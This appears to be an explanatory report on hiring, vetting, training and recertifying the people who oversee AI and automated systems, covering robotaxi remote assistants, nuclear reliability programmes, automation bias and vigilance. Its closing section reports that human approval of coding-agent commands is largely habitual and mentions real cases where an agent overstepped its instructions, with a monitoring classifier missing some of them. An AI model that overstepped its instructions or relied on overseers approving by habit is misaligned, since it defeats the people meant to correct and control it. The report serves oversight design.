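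A structured interview puts the same job-related questions to every candidate, and the interviewers score the answers against a guide they wrote beforehand. An interviewer might ask a candidate for overseer, "Tell me about a time when you stopped a piece of work that other people wanted to finish." Combining selection methods also helps. When Sackett and colleagues averaged over all combinations of one to five common methods, the mean validity was .47, compared with .51 using the older validity estimates.

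These studies mostly measured supervisors' ratings of overall performance. An overseer who answers quickly and gets on with everyone may earn a good rating while missing rare errors that the supervisor never hears about. An oversight team therefore needs at least one test in which candidates have to find errors.

### Building a work sample from past errors

In a work sample, the candidate does a piece of the job, and an oversight team can build one from its own logs. May Mobility already turns badly handled sessions into simulations for training, and Waymo trains its agents on playbacks of recorded events. An oversight team could use similar recordings to test applicants.

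The team might test candidates on 40 past cases, ten that the system got wrong and 30 that it got right, including some where the right output looked odd. The ten should include errors that the overseers on duty missed, or the test will favour candidates who miss the same errors as the current team. After someone has removed names and private details, two experienced overseers separately decide on the right response to each case, using only what was visible at the time. If they still disagree about a case after discussing it, it is a poor test question, though it may be useful in the interview.

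Sackett and colleagues warn that work samples and job knowledge tests generally don't suit entry-level jobs where people learn the skills after being hired. Few applicants will have seen the AI system before, so the test should come with a short briefing on the rules and the tool. That way it measures how well candidates apply what they have just read. For each case, candidates accept the output, reject it or escalate, and give a one-sentence reason.

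Missed errors and false alarms need separate scores, since a candidate who rejects everything will catch every error. Suppose a test contains ten errors and 30 correct outputs. One candidate catches eight errors and wrongly rejects three correct outputs, while another catches nine but wrongly rejects 15. If a miss is *k* times as bad as a false alarm, the first candidate's mistakes add up to 2*k* + 3 and the second's to *k* + 15, so the second candidate is better only if a miss is more than 12 times as bad. The team should decide how much worse a miss is before it sees any scores.

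Ten errors are too few to rank candidates of similar ability. Someone who would catch 80% of such errors in the long run will catch six or fewer out of ten about 12% of the time. The test also can't show whether a candidate stays alert over a long shift, because a quarter of its cases are errors, and errors may be far rarer in operation.

Current overseers should take the test before candidates do. If they do no better than office staff who have read the same briefing, the test probably doesn't measure ability to do the job. A small team can't do much more validation than this on its own. With ten hires, an observed correlation of .4 between test scores and job performance is compatible with a true value anywhere between about −.3 and .8. The team should instead choose methods that have worked elsewhere, and use the certification test after training as a second chance to catch hiring mistakes.

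### What companies check before hiring

The letters to Senator Markey describe how seven companies decide whom to trust with a driverless vehicle.

| Company | Licence and driving record | Criminal or background check | Drug and alcohol checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | US licence, five years of driving history, clean record | None described | Before hiring; later on reasonable suspicion |
| May Mobility | US licence, driving record check | Criminal records in several jurisdictions, sex offender database | No tests described; questions about sobriety before every shift |
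| Motional | US licence, with exceptions for disability | Background check, contents not given | Tests possible if someone shows signs of impairment |
| Nuro | US licence, clean record | None described | Regular drug tests modelled on federal transport rules |
| Tesla | US licence held for three years, clean record | Criminal check | Before hiring; later at random, on suspicion and after accidents |
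| Waymo | US or Philippine licence, five years with a clean record | Criminal check | Before hiring; later at random and on suspicion |
| Zoox | Licence, driving record check | Background check, contents not given | Drug screening before hiring |

Some of these requirements serve both decisions. Interiano explains that Aurora asks for a licence so it can check an applicant's driving record and exclude people with serious offences. Years of experience predict performance poorly, so checking the record is a better reason to ask for five years of driving than the idea that people who have held a licence longer make better assistants. Waymo also tests applicants for colour blindness and spatial recognition, which directly affect how well someone can read a street through cameras. Zoox requires strong computer and communication skills.

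The letters describe few checks on motives. None mentions asking about debts, outside employers or ties to a competitor, although any of these could give an overseer a reason to misuse their access. A robotaxi company may reasonably decide that its assistants have too little power to justify such questions. Omitting them is harder to defend when an overseer can read millions of people's conversations or change what a model is allowed to do.

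AI laboratories have published much less about this. In 2025 and 2026, OpenAI described the reviewers who read flagged conversations as trained. No laboratory appears to have published as specific a list of its checks on staff with sensitive access as those in the senator's file. A laboratory could publish the types of check it makes for each level of access without telling an attacker much.

The checks would also have to differ. Past misuse of confidential records matters a great deal for a reviewer, while a driving record is irrelevant. A personal connection to someone whose account comes up for review matters just as much, but no check at hiring can anticipate it, so reviewers need a standing duty to declare such conflicts and hand the case to a colleague.

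### The dispute over Waymo's agents in the Philippines

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey criticises Waymo for being the only one of the seven companies with remote assistants overseas, and the only one where a substantial share of remote assistants have no US driving licence. It argues that a Philippine licence can't replace an American exam because the rules of the road differ between countries. It also objects that foreign laws may govern the data and that signals take longer to arrive.

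The criticism comes from both parties. Markey is a Democrat, and Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that Buddy Carter, a Republican congressman, asked the Transportation Department to investigate the Philippine operation as a possible risk to road safety and national security.

Waymo replied that its Philippine agents must have a clean driving record and a local licence, which it continuously verifies. They must pass drug tests and speak English at an upper-intermediate level (B2 on the European scale) or higher. They also learn local road rules. Outside vendors supervise them, with Waymo directly involved.

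The objection about delay looks weak. Waymo gives a typical one-way delay of 250 milliseconds for its overseas centres and 150 for its American ones, and the extra tenth of a second matters little in an exchange that takes several seconds. The senator's office cites a study as evidence that a delay of 300 milliseconds is dangerous, but that study was about remote driving.

The licence is a more serious issue, but a US licence is only indirect evidence that an assistant knows the relevant rules. An assistant may have passed the exam twenty years ago in a state where Waymo doesn't operate. Motional exempts a few assistants who can't get a licence because of a physical disability, and nothing suggests that they know less about traffic law. A written test on each city's rules, including questions on stopped school buses, would be better evidence for every assistant, wherever they live. Markey's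 office asks whether the assistant involved in the school bus violation held a US licence. The answer would be useful, but one case can't show whether assistants with or without a US licence make more mistakes.

Waymo could largely settle this part of the dispute by publishing error rates for American and Philippine agents on the same types of request, since it already grades agents on correctness. Those figures wouldn't resolve the security concerns. An employer checking someone abroad depends on the quality of foreign records and on a vendor's honesty, and may find it harder to take legal action if an agent misuses access. Waymo limits the potential harm from such misuse by reserving the most powerful functions for American staff.

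### Vetting after hiring

People's circumstances can change after a pre-hire check, so Waymo pulls its agents' driving records periodically and tests a random 45% of agents for drugs and alcohol every three months. If each draw is independent, an agent has a 9% chance (0.55⁴) of not being selected in a year, so about 91% of agents are tested at least once a year. The average agent is tested 1.8 times a year.

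Waymo could test every agent within nine months by drawing first from those it hadn't yet tested, but an agent who had just passed would know the next test was months away. Independent draws keep all agents uncertain about when they will next be tested, though some go untested for a year.

A random test may miss someone who drinks before a shift on a day without a test. May Mobility asks its assistants before each shift whether they are sober and rested, and a manager assesses whether they can do the job that day. An assistant can lie about being sober, but the manager may notice. None of these measures can show whether an assistant is selling camera footage.

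American nuclear programmes go much further. The Department of Energy's Human Reliability Program covers people whose jobs give them access to nuclear explosives and certain nuclear materials. Under federal regulations (eCFR), candidates need a high-level security clearance and must not have used hallucinogens in the past five years. Each year they undergo a supervisor's review, a medical assessment, a management evaluation and a security review, as well as random drug and alcohol tests. Some posts also require a counterintelligence evaluation.

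The Department of Energy's *What Is the HRP?* explains that the medical assessment for new members includes a psychological test and a partly scripted interview. A doctor combines the results with information on legal drug use and decides whether the person is medically qualified. Members must also report a condition that needs medication and, according to the text on FindLaw, any behaviour by a certified colleague that could point to a reliability problem. The eCFR's *Human Reliability Program* page shows that the department changed these rules shortly before 10 July 2026, so anyone copying a detail should check the current text.

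The Defense Department runs a similar programme for people who work with nuclear weapons, and its *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015) sets out the mandatory procedures. ClearanceJobs' *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) Explained* (2025) says that people who lose certification can regain it if the reason for the loss no longer exists and they meet the current standards. An oversight team should also give members a way to return, because this makes it easier for them to admit a drinking problem or depression early.

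Few figures are public on how often these programmes remove people for cause. The Oak Ridge Institute for Science and Education's *Personnel Security Assurance Program* (2001) covers an earlier Energy Department programme from 1992 to 2000. Generally, less than 5% of each year's removals resulted from conduct that cast doubt on someone's loyalty, trustworthiness or reliability. Most removals were administrative, for reasons such as retirements, late paperwork and job changes. The share of all staff removed for cause must have been smaller than 5%, because that figure is a share of removals only. It also doesn't count unreliable people the programme failed to notice.

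More testing isn't always worthwhile, even in nuclear work. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) proposes a lower rate of random drug testing, based on risk, for most employees of the companies the agency licenses. An oversight team can likewise start with frequent tests and reduce them if they find almost nothing, as long as it remembers that part of their benefit is deterrence.

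### Why most people who fail a screen are innocent

Screening works worst for rare betrayals, which are often what an organisation fears most. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) shows why with a hypothetical agency of 10,000 employees, ten of whom are spies. Everyone takes a polygraph, which records physical signs such as heart rate during questioning. The Council assumes the test is more accurate than the evidence supports.

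If examiners set the test to catch 80% of the spies, eight of the ten fail it, but so do 1,598 innocent employees, so only about one in 200 of those who fail is a spy. If examiners use a stricter threshold to protect the innocent, only 39 innocent employees fail, but eight of the spies pass.

The arithmetic applies to any screen. If *p* is the share of people who are guilty, *s* the share of guilty people who fail and *f* the share of innocent people who fail, then the share of failures that are guilty is

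(p × s) ÷ (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

With the sensitive setting, *p* is 0.001, *s* is 0.8 and *f* is 0.16, so the proportion of people who fail who are spies is 0.005. Innocent employees outnumber spies by 999 to one, so even if the test wrongly fails only a small share of them, many more innocent people fail than there are spies. For at least half of the people who fail to be spies, no more than eight of the 9,990 innocent employees could fail.

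At the same rates, an oversight team of ten has about a 1% chance of including a traitor and an 83% chance that at least one innocent member fails the test. A manager who dismissed everyone who failed would almost certainly be dismissing loyal people, and the rest of the team would know it.

A failed screening test is more likely to be correct when the problem is more common. If 5% of applicants had a disqualifying habit, one in five of those who failed the same imperfect test would actually have it. Drug tests and court record checks are also more accurate than polygraphs, and they look for something that has already happened.

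The National Research Council concluded that polygraphs weren't accurate enough to rely on for screening staff in federal agencies. They may still deter some people and lead others to confess, but that depends on people believing the test works, and managers who believe it does may relax other precautions. The Council advised any agency that still uses polygraphs to treat a failure only as a reason to investigate further. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*, the number of employees covered by the department's polygraph programme fell from more than 20,000 to between 2,000 and 2,500 in 2006–2007.

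Insider risk is the chance that someone with legitimate access misuses it, whether deliberately, under pressure or through carelessness. If an oversight team uses software to score its members for this risk, it should treat a high score as a reason to look further, not as evidence of guilt. An unusual pattern of log-ins, for example, is grounds to check the log and perhaps ask the person about it.

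### What background checks miss

*A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) collects cases from nuclear facilities, banks, armies and intelligence agencies in which trusted people did great harm.

Vetting at hiring would have found nothing on some insiders who later committed crimes. Leonid Smirnov had worked at a Russian nuclear facility for many years before he stole 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in 1992. Vetting can also miss people who are already guilty. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, passed lie detector tests while he was spying for Moscow. Robert Hanssen, who spied for Moscow from inside the FBI, searched the bureau's database for his own name to find out whether he was under investigation. Overseers therefore shouldn't be able to see or edit the records that the organisation would use to investigate them.

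Honest people can also be forced to help an attacker. In 2004 thieves took £26 million from the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland, where two managers had to act together to open the vault, by kidnapping the families of two managers. A court later acquitted one of the managers of taking part willingly. The two-person rule failed because the thieves could identify and reach both people, and no one could have predicted this from either man's past. An oversight team that guards something valuable should keep its rota private and give members a discreet way to signal that someone is threatening them.

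In other cases the warning signs were obvious and nobody acted. Major Nidal Hasan defended suicide bombers in front of colleagues and supervisors for years before he killed 13 people at Fort Hood, Texas, in 2009. Removing an officer was slow and troublesome, the army was short of psychiatrists, and Hasan was about to move to another base, where others would have to deal with him. His official evaluations were all positive. Sharif Mobley worked at five American nuclear plants between 2002 and 2008 and told fellow union members to "look out" if a holy war came. None of them seems to have reported it. Mobley was arrested in Yemen in 2010 over alleged involvement in al-Qaeda.

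Bunn and Sagan also cite a study of insiders who sabotaged computer systems, 97% of whom had worried colleagues or supervisors beforehand. Because the study covered only known saboteurs, that figure doesn't show how many people worried their colleagues and never sabotaged anything. They probably far outnumber the saboteurs, for the same reason that most people who fail a polygraph are innocent. In 92% of the cases, the sabotage followed a bad event at work, such as a demotion, a dispute or a dismissal. This finding is easier to use, because an organisation knows when it is about to demote someone and can review that person's access the same day without accusing them of anything.

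Bunn and Sagan chose their cases because something had gone wrong, so the collection leaves out would-be thieves whom a background check turned away, and it can't show how often vetting succeeds. The cases do show that vetting isn't enough on its own, and that an organization also has to limit access and have colleagues check one another's work.

### What vetting costs

Vetting intrudes on the privacy of every team member, including the great majority who would never have done harm. The Energy Department's programme requires people to disclose medical conditions and sign waivers that let officials share information about them. That may be justified for someone who handles nuclear weapons, but it would be hard to justify for a remote assistant whose advice a self-driving vehicle can reject. An organisation can reduce the intrusion by matching the checks to the harm a person in each role could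 do, and by leaving medical details with a doctor who tells the manager only whether the person is fit for duty.

Delay also causes problems when a small team has an empty seat. According to ClearanceJobs, the Defense Department's manual allows interim certification with limited duties while a new investigation replaces an outdated one. An oversight team can similarly let a new member answer low-risk requests while the remaining checks continue. But it should keep to those limits even when it is busy, which is when a manager will most want to ignore them.

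Some good candidates fail by mistake, and others never apply because they don't want an employer looking through their past. A fair procedure keeps some of them. Auditors at the Department of Energy (2017) found that the rules required prompt written notice when the department removed someone's certification immediately, but not when it called the removal temporary. An official told them that the rules were meant to give everyone a notice. Hasan's case suggests that supervisors won't use a removal procedure that is too burdensome, so an oversight team should be able to take someone off duty within minutes. It should then give the person written reasons within a few days and a chance to correct the record, so that a quick removal doesn't leave them without an explanation.

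Finally, strict selection tends to produce a team of similar people. If half of White candidates passed a cognitive test, only about 21% of Black candidates would pass, given the gap in average scores and assuming bell curves of equal width. With a structured interview, which predicts performance better, the figure would be about 41%. Requirements for a licence, a degree or a particular career narrow the pool further. May Mobility strongly prefers assistants with a degree in a field related to autonomous vehicles, and Tesla looks for experience in ride-hailing or other work in vehicles. Each preference makes sense for one hire, but a team of only former drivers may overlook problems that a wheelchair user or a cyclist would notice. For each vacancy, a team of ten can ask which of the system's past errors no current member caught, and look for someone who would have caught them.

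## Training, certifying and recertifying overseers

A work sample shows that a candidate can spot some of the system's past errors after a short briefing. Before handling live cases, the new overseer still has to learn the rules, the tools and how the system tends to fail, and the organisation needs evidence that they have done so. It needs fresh evidence later because people forget and the system changes.

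### From the classroom to the first live case

The letters to Senator Markey describe the driverless-car companies' training in outline. Put together, they give a sequence that other oversight teams could follow.

1. *Classroom work.* Waymo lectures trainees on what its driving software can do. Tesla teaches its operators to read a car's condition and choose the right command for each situation. Aurora adds a course on managing fatigue.
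2. *Simulation.* Trainees answer recorded requests. Mistakes harm nobody, and an instructor can give the same difficult event to every trainee.
3. *Shadowing.* The trainee sits beside an experienced overseer and picks up what recordings leave out, such as how to hand over an open case at the end of a shift.
4. *Supervised live work.* The trainee answers real requests while someone watches. At May Mobility this begins with vehicles on non-public roads and only then moves to public ones.
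5. *Test.* May Mobility scores trainees against a standard rubric on their knowledge of the rules and their performance in simulation.
6. *Sign-off.* At Tesla, a team lead evaluates operators after training and again after they have worked through simulated cases. Only those with a passing score may support cars in service.

The test can come earlier in training. May Mobility's trainees must pass theirs before they work with a live vehicle, which protects the public better than testing them afterwards. A second test after the supervised work would catch people who do well in simulation but struggle when a real car is waiting.

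Motional is the only company that gives a total length for its training, about 60 days of classroom instruction, closed-course practice and supervised work. That figure is hard to use as a benchmark because a trainee could encounter two emergency scenes or twenty in that time. A team should also set a minimum number of cases of each kind.

Waymo certifies its agents separately for each type of request, and an instructor evaluates them at each level. A new agent can start on cabin checks while still learning to suggest paths, so the company gets useful work early without trusting the agent with everything at once. The drawback is that a case can change after it arrives, as when an agent opens a cabin check and finds an unconscious passenger. Each certificate therefore has to cover recognising cases that go beyond it and knowing whom to call.

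Section 227.38(f) of the California Department of Motor Vehicles' regulations requires a company that tests driverless cars to maintain a training programme for its remote operators and certify that they have completed it. Zoox says in its letter that its training conforms to this rule. Nuro says that the department reviews Nuro's California assistants and lists them on the company's permits. Since each company runs its own programme, two operators who both satisfy the rule may have passed very different tests. None of the seven letters gives a pass mark or a failure rate.

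### How long a certification test should be

As with the work sample used in hiring, luck can decide the result of a short test, and a longer one reduces its effect.

Suppose candidates must answer at least 80% of the cases correctly. In the long run, a strong candidate would get 90% right and a weak one 70%. If the cases are independent, the chance of exactly *k* right answers out of *n* is

C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

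where *p* is the candidate's long-run share of right answers and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* cases from *n*. On a 20-case test the pass mark is 16. The weak candidate's chance of getting exactly 16 right is 4,845 × 0.7¹⁶ × 0.3⁴, or 13.0%. Adding the chances for 17 (7.2%), 18 (2.8%), 19 (0.7%) and 20 (0.1%) gives a 23.8% chance of passing. The same sum for the other combinations gives the table below.

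| Length of test | Pass mark | Strong candidate passes | Weak candidate passes | Weak candidate passes within three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 cases | 16 | 96% | 24% | 56% |
| 100 cases | 80 | 99.9% | 2% | 5% |

Almost anyone allowed unlimited retakes would eventually pass the short test and be certified. A team that allows retakes should use new cases each time and cap the number of attempts.

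Renewal tests have the opposite problem of sometimes failing strong overseers. A strong overseer who takes the 20-case test every six months has a 23% chance of failing at least once in three years. A team of ten strong overseers would therefore send someone to unnecessary remedial training about once a year. With 100 cases, a strong overseer's chance of failing at least once in three years is about 0.5%.

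At one minute per case, the longer test takes an hour and 40 minutes. The team can spread it over several days, and can count scored simulation exercises from the course towards the total if the trainee hasn't seen those cases before.

Nineteen correct cabin checks shouldn't make up for telling a car to pass a stopped school bus, but they can if the test is graded on an average mark. Waymo's separate certificates deal with part of this problem, and a team can also make certain mistakes an automatic fail. It should keep that list short, because each addition makes a good candidate more likely to fail by chance. Someone who handles each of five critical cases correctly 98% of the time will still get at least one wrong in about 10% of tests.

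### Whether training reduces automation bias

*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) reports an experiment at the Berlin Institute of Technology that compared telling trainees the system makes mistakes with letting them be caught out by one.

Experimenters recruited 24 engineering students, one of whom they later excluded, to run a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid raised the alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. The experimenters warned all the students that the aid could fail and told them to check it. For half the students, the aid gave no alert for two of the ten faults in training, and the experimenters gave them feedback on what they had missed. The others trained with an aid that detected every fault.

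All the students then worked with the aid for 100 minutes. It handled the first nine faults correctly and missed the tenth. Of the students who had only received the warning, 80% missed that fault too, compared with 18% of those who had experienced missed alarms in training. When the aid missed another fault shortly afterwards, the figures were 22% and 18%. The students who had only received the warning had apparently learned from a single real failure to watch the system for themselves.

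For the last fault, the aid raised the alarm but gave a false diagnosis, and 74% of the students ordered the wrong repair. Practice with missed alarms made no difference to this error. Bahner and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment that gave trainees false diagnoses instead. Those trainees later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly than people who had only heard a warning, but they didn't watch the system more closely while the aid was silent.

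Practice on one kind of failure prepares trainees for that kind and perhaps no other. If an AI tool for brain scans can overlook a bleed, flag one that isn't there or put an urgent patient low in the queue, trainees need to experience all three. They also need to practise drawing conclusions, because a fifth of the students who accepted the false diagnosis had looked at every reading they needed to disprove it. An instructor can help by asking trainees what the readings imply before revealing the system's answer.

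These results come from small groups of students, and two people account for the 18%. The students took the test on the same day as the training, so it can't show how long the benefit lasts. Every student received a warning, so the experiment shows only that failures added something to the warnings, not that warnings are useless.

A trial of trained physicians gives more reason to doubt that awareness is enough. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports on 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on language models, which included how to evaluate their output critically. In the summer of 2025, each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore recommendations from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. According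 to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted the model.

Doctors given the error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given the flawed ones scored 73.3%. The adjusted gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). That gap is an average over all six cases, so if the two groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, the errors lowered scores by an average of about 28 points on the other three.

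This trial shows that a large effect remained after 20 hours of instruction, so an organisation shouldn't treat a certificate of attendance as evidence that someone will catch errors. The trial can't measure what the course achieved, because both groups had taken it, and untrained doctors might have done even worse.

The mammogram study that the EDPS cites found that expertise doesn't remove the bias either. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review, reports that when the suggested rating was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly dropped from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. The researchers had deliberately made the first ten suggestions correct so that the readers would trust the system. A training course that shows only the system's successes builds the same trust unintentionally.

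Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the older research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and concluded that training and instructions can't prevent automation bias. This is compatible with the Berlin results, where practice on failures reduced some errors but didn't eliminate them. A team should therefore include real failures in its training, but it also has to check overseers on duty, for example with seeded tests, which hide known errors among real cases.

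### How skill fades when the machine does most of the work

An overseer who relies on a good system gets less practice at the underlying task. A doctor who waits for a tool to highlight a suspicious spot may search the rest of the image less carefully, and the habit may persist when the tool is off. This matters because an overseer has to do the task unaided to notice the system's mistakes.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. One measure of quality is the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced an AI detection tool in late 2021. It compared 795 examinations from the three months before the tool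 arrived with 648 from the three months after, both done without the tool. The detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a relative drop of about a fifth.

The tool may not have caused the fall. The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so anything else that changed at the same time could have caused it. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), suggests that workload may have contributed. The total number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, and doctors who are tired or rushed may find less. He also thinks three months is a short time for very experienced doctors to lose a basic skill, which suggests a change of habit more than a loss of ability.

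A newer trial found no such decline. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had an AI tool, while they used it and after it was removed. They measured the share of colonoscopies that found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. Among the six experienced doctors, it was 28.3% before, 26.7% with AI and 27.2% afterwards. Among the seven less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% afterwards. After adjustment for differences between patients, their rate afterwards was not significantly different from their rate before.

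The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of about five percentage points to a rise of about two, so a decline nearly as large as the Polish one remains possible. Three of the less experienced doctors did only 14, 17 and 25 examinations in the last phase. The circumstances also differed, because the Polish doctors switched between working with and without AI, while the Norwegians gave it up completely and may have become more careful again. The Norwegian trial had no separate comparison group either.

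AI assistance might even help beginners learn. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that doctors who had trained with it got better results in later examinations, but the study included only six people. An oversight team can't tell from this literature whether its members will lose skill, so it has to measure their unaided performance.

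### Practice without the system and refresher intervals

The simplest way to preserve and measure an overseer's skill is to have them judge cases without seeing the machine's answer. A radiologist can read a batch of past scans with the tool's marks hidden, write down a finding and then compare it with the tool's. A reviewer at an AI laboratory can judge old conversations without seeing the filter's score. A remote assistant can choose a path from a recording before seeing the vehicle's proposed path. Because these are past cases, no patient or passenger has to do without the system's help.

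How often overseers should practise depends partly on how quickly the skill fades. If the Polish decline was real, it appeared within three months, so a six-month interval would be too long. If the Norwegian result is a better guide, six months may be fine. Since a session of 20 cases takes less than an hour, a team could reasonably start with one every three months and lengthen the interval if scores don't fall.

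The team should pool those scores before judging them. Suppose the share of right answers falls from 90% to 80% between two sessions. If one overseer judges 20 cases in each session, chance typically moves the score by about 11 points, so nobody could tell a real fall from bad luck. If ten overseers judge 200 cases between them in each session, chance typically moves it by about 3.5 points, so a 10-point fall would stand out. The cases in the two sessions should be about equally hard, or the comparison will measure the difference between the cases.

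The interval should also depend on how much practice the job itself provides. Suppose a team of ten handles 12 collisions a year, shared evenly. Each overseer then handles an average of 0.6 collisions in six months. If collisions occur at random, the chance that a given overseer handles none in that time is e⁻⁰·⁶, or 55%. With six-monthly renewals, more than half the team would reach each renewal with no practice since the simulation in their previous training.

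Overseers stay in practice on requests they handle several times a shift, so the team mainly needs to check that they haven't picked up bad habits. They need to rehearse rare, serious cases most often. According to Waymo's letter, all its agents undergo recertification training every six months. A single interval is easy to administer, but it probably gives agents more training than they need on routine requests and too little on emergencies. Waymo doesn't say whether agents have to pass the original tests again. If they only attend a course, recertification doesn't show that they can still do the work.

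A mistake between renewals can reveal a gap in an overseer's skills. Tesla takes an operator off active duty for coaching when an audit finds such a gap. Waymo withdraws certification immediately after a mistake, which may affect how willingly agents report their own errors. In either case, the overseer should return only after correctly handling new cases of the same type, since repeating the original case would mostly test memory.

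### Retraining after an update

Overseers learn where a system tends to fail and look hardest there, but a software update can make that knowledge out of date. Suppose version one of a brain scan tool often misses bleeding on blurred images, and version two handles those well but misreads scans taken after surgery. A radiologist who trained on version one will waste time on blurred images and may trust the tool on the scans where it has become worse. The Berlin experiments suggest that the old training won't help with the new fault, because the students stayed wary only of the function that had failed.

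An update can reduce a tool's total errors and still introduce kinds that its overseers don't recognize. Suppose the developers run the old and new versions on the same 1,000 past scans. The old version makes 50 errors and the new one makes 30, but only ten of those 30 are errors that the old version also made. Errors have fallen by 40%, but the overseers have never seen two-thirds of the errors the new version makes.

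This comparison also provides the training material. Before the release, experienced overseers can sort the 20 new errors into types and decide which ones people could plausibly catch. The rest of the team then practises on these errors, mixed with correct outputs, and takes a short test. If the new errors all belong to one type of case, only the certificate for that type needs to lapse, which is another advantage of Waymo's system. Until enough people have passed, the team can send those cases to the overseers who did the sorting or keep using the old version to handle them.

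Past scans won't reveal every new fault. Some appear only with new patients or equipment, or as performance drifts between releases, when there is no obvious prompt to retrain overseers. The people who review monthly error patterns should therefore be able to order retraining themselves when they find a kind of mistake the course doesn't cover.

According to Zoox's letter, the company gives its assistants additional training when it updates their tools or extends the area its robotaxis serve. Both triggers make sense. A new district, for example, may have tram lines or school zones that an assistant has never handled. The letter doesn't list updates to the driving software as a trigger, although those are the most likely to change what the car gets wrong.

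A company that updates its software every week can't put everyone through a course each time. It can run the comparison for every release, send a short note when the errors are familiar, and require practice and a test when a new type of error appears or a familiar one becomes much more common. If new types keep appearing faster than the team can learn them, the company should release less often.

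Changes to the rules need the same treatment, even when the software stays the same. When OpenAI loosened its criteria for referring users to the police, the correct answer changed for some conversations its reviewers were reading. After such a change, the team should check its test questions and replace any outdated answers before anyone retakes the test.

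## Keeping judgement reliable on duty and measuring what is missed

A certificate shows that an overseer could catch errors on the day of the test. On duty, the same person spends hours with a system that is nearly always right, and may miss far more errors than the test suggested. An organisation can limit these misses by arranging the work well. To find out whether the arrangements help, it has to count the misses, which is hard because nobody notices a missed error at the time.

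### Why capable people miss errors

In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why radar operators overlooked signals. He had volunteers watch a pointer that moved round a blank dial in equal steps, and report the rare occasions when it made a double jump. They missed about 15% of the double jumps in the first half-hour and about a quarter in the second, and got only slightly worse after that. Psychologists call this fall in detection the vigilance decrement.

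Researchers disagree about why attention declines during long periods of monitoring. Some think dull work lets the mind wander, which would make varied tasks the best remedy. Others think watching for rare events is hard mental work that wears people out, which would favour rest. An oversight team can't easily tell which explanation fits its own members, so it makes sense to offer both varied tasks and rest.

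People also miss more when the things they are looking for are rare, whether or not they are tired, because they give up sooner when they expect to find nothing. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures of everyday objects. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

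Fleck and Mitroff (2007) questioned how serious this was. They found that people corrected many of their misses if they could take back their last answer, so some of the misses were probably hasty key presses. Wolfe's group then let people correct their answers while searching simulated luggage, and they still missed many rare targets. An "undo" button that works for a few seconds is therefore worth the small effort of adding it, but it will prevent only some of the misses.

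An AI system may make fewer than one error in a hundred outputs, and the errors may be hard to spot. When errors are this rare, false alarms discourage overseers from objecting. Suppose one output in a thousand is wrong, and an overseer rejects 90% of the wrong outputs and 5% of the right ones. Fewer than one in 50 of their rejections will be justified, and after enough unjustified rejections, most people start to accept outputs they doubt.

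### Approving by habit

Coding agents offer an unusually large record of people approving an AI system's actions. Anthropic's Claude Code writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. In its original default mode, it asked permission before running a command or changing a file. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accepted 93% of these prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) put the figure at 97%.

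Most commands are probably harmless, and a perfect reviewer would approve those too, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. The contrast with plans is better evidence, because users reject 39% of the whole plans that Claude Code presents for approval. A plan gives users something to have an opinion about, while prompts for single commands can interrupt a developer dozens or hundreds of times a day. Many users stop answering these prompts, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with them switched off.

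Anthropic also tested this directly by hiring 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text was false, so approving it ran nothing dangerous. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more prompts.

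The testers worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own to lose, so trained overseers would probably do better. Each tester also saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% comes from comparing different people. Those who got through 50 prompts may have been clicking quickly from the start. Still, with a miss rate of 86%, such prompts are far from being a safeguard.

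Anthropic's remedy is to have an AI classifier check each action and block dangerous ones. It blocked 89% of the commands in the same test. Anthropic makes the classifier and benefits when customers leave its agents running longer, so an independent repeat would be welcome. An earlier version missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped its instructions, a figure Anthropic calls "the honest number". The company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves.

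An oversight team can divide the work the same way, with software approving routine cases and people judging the few that need thought. The overseers then have fewer prompts to approve without proper review, but someone has to check a sample of what the software approves.

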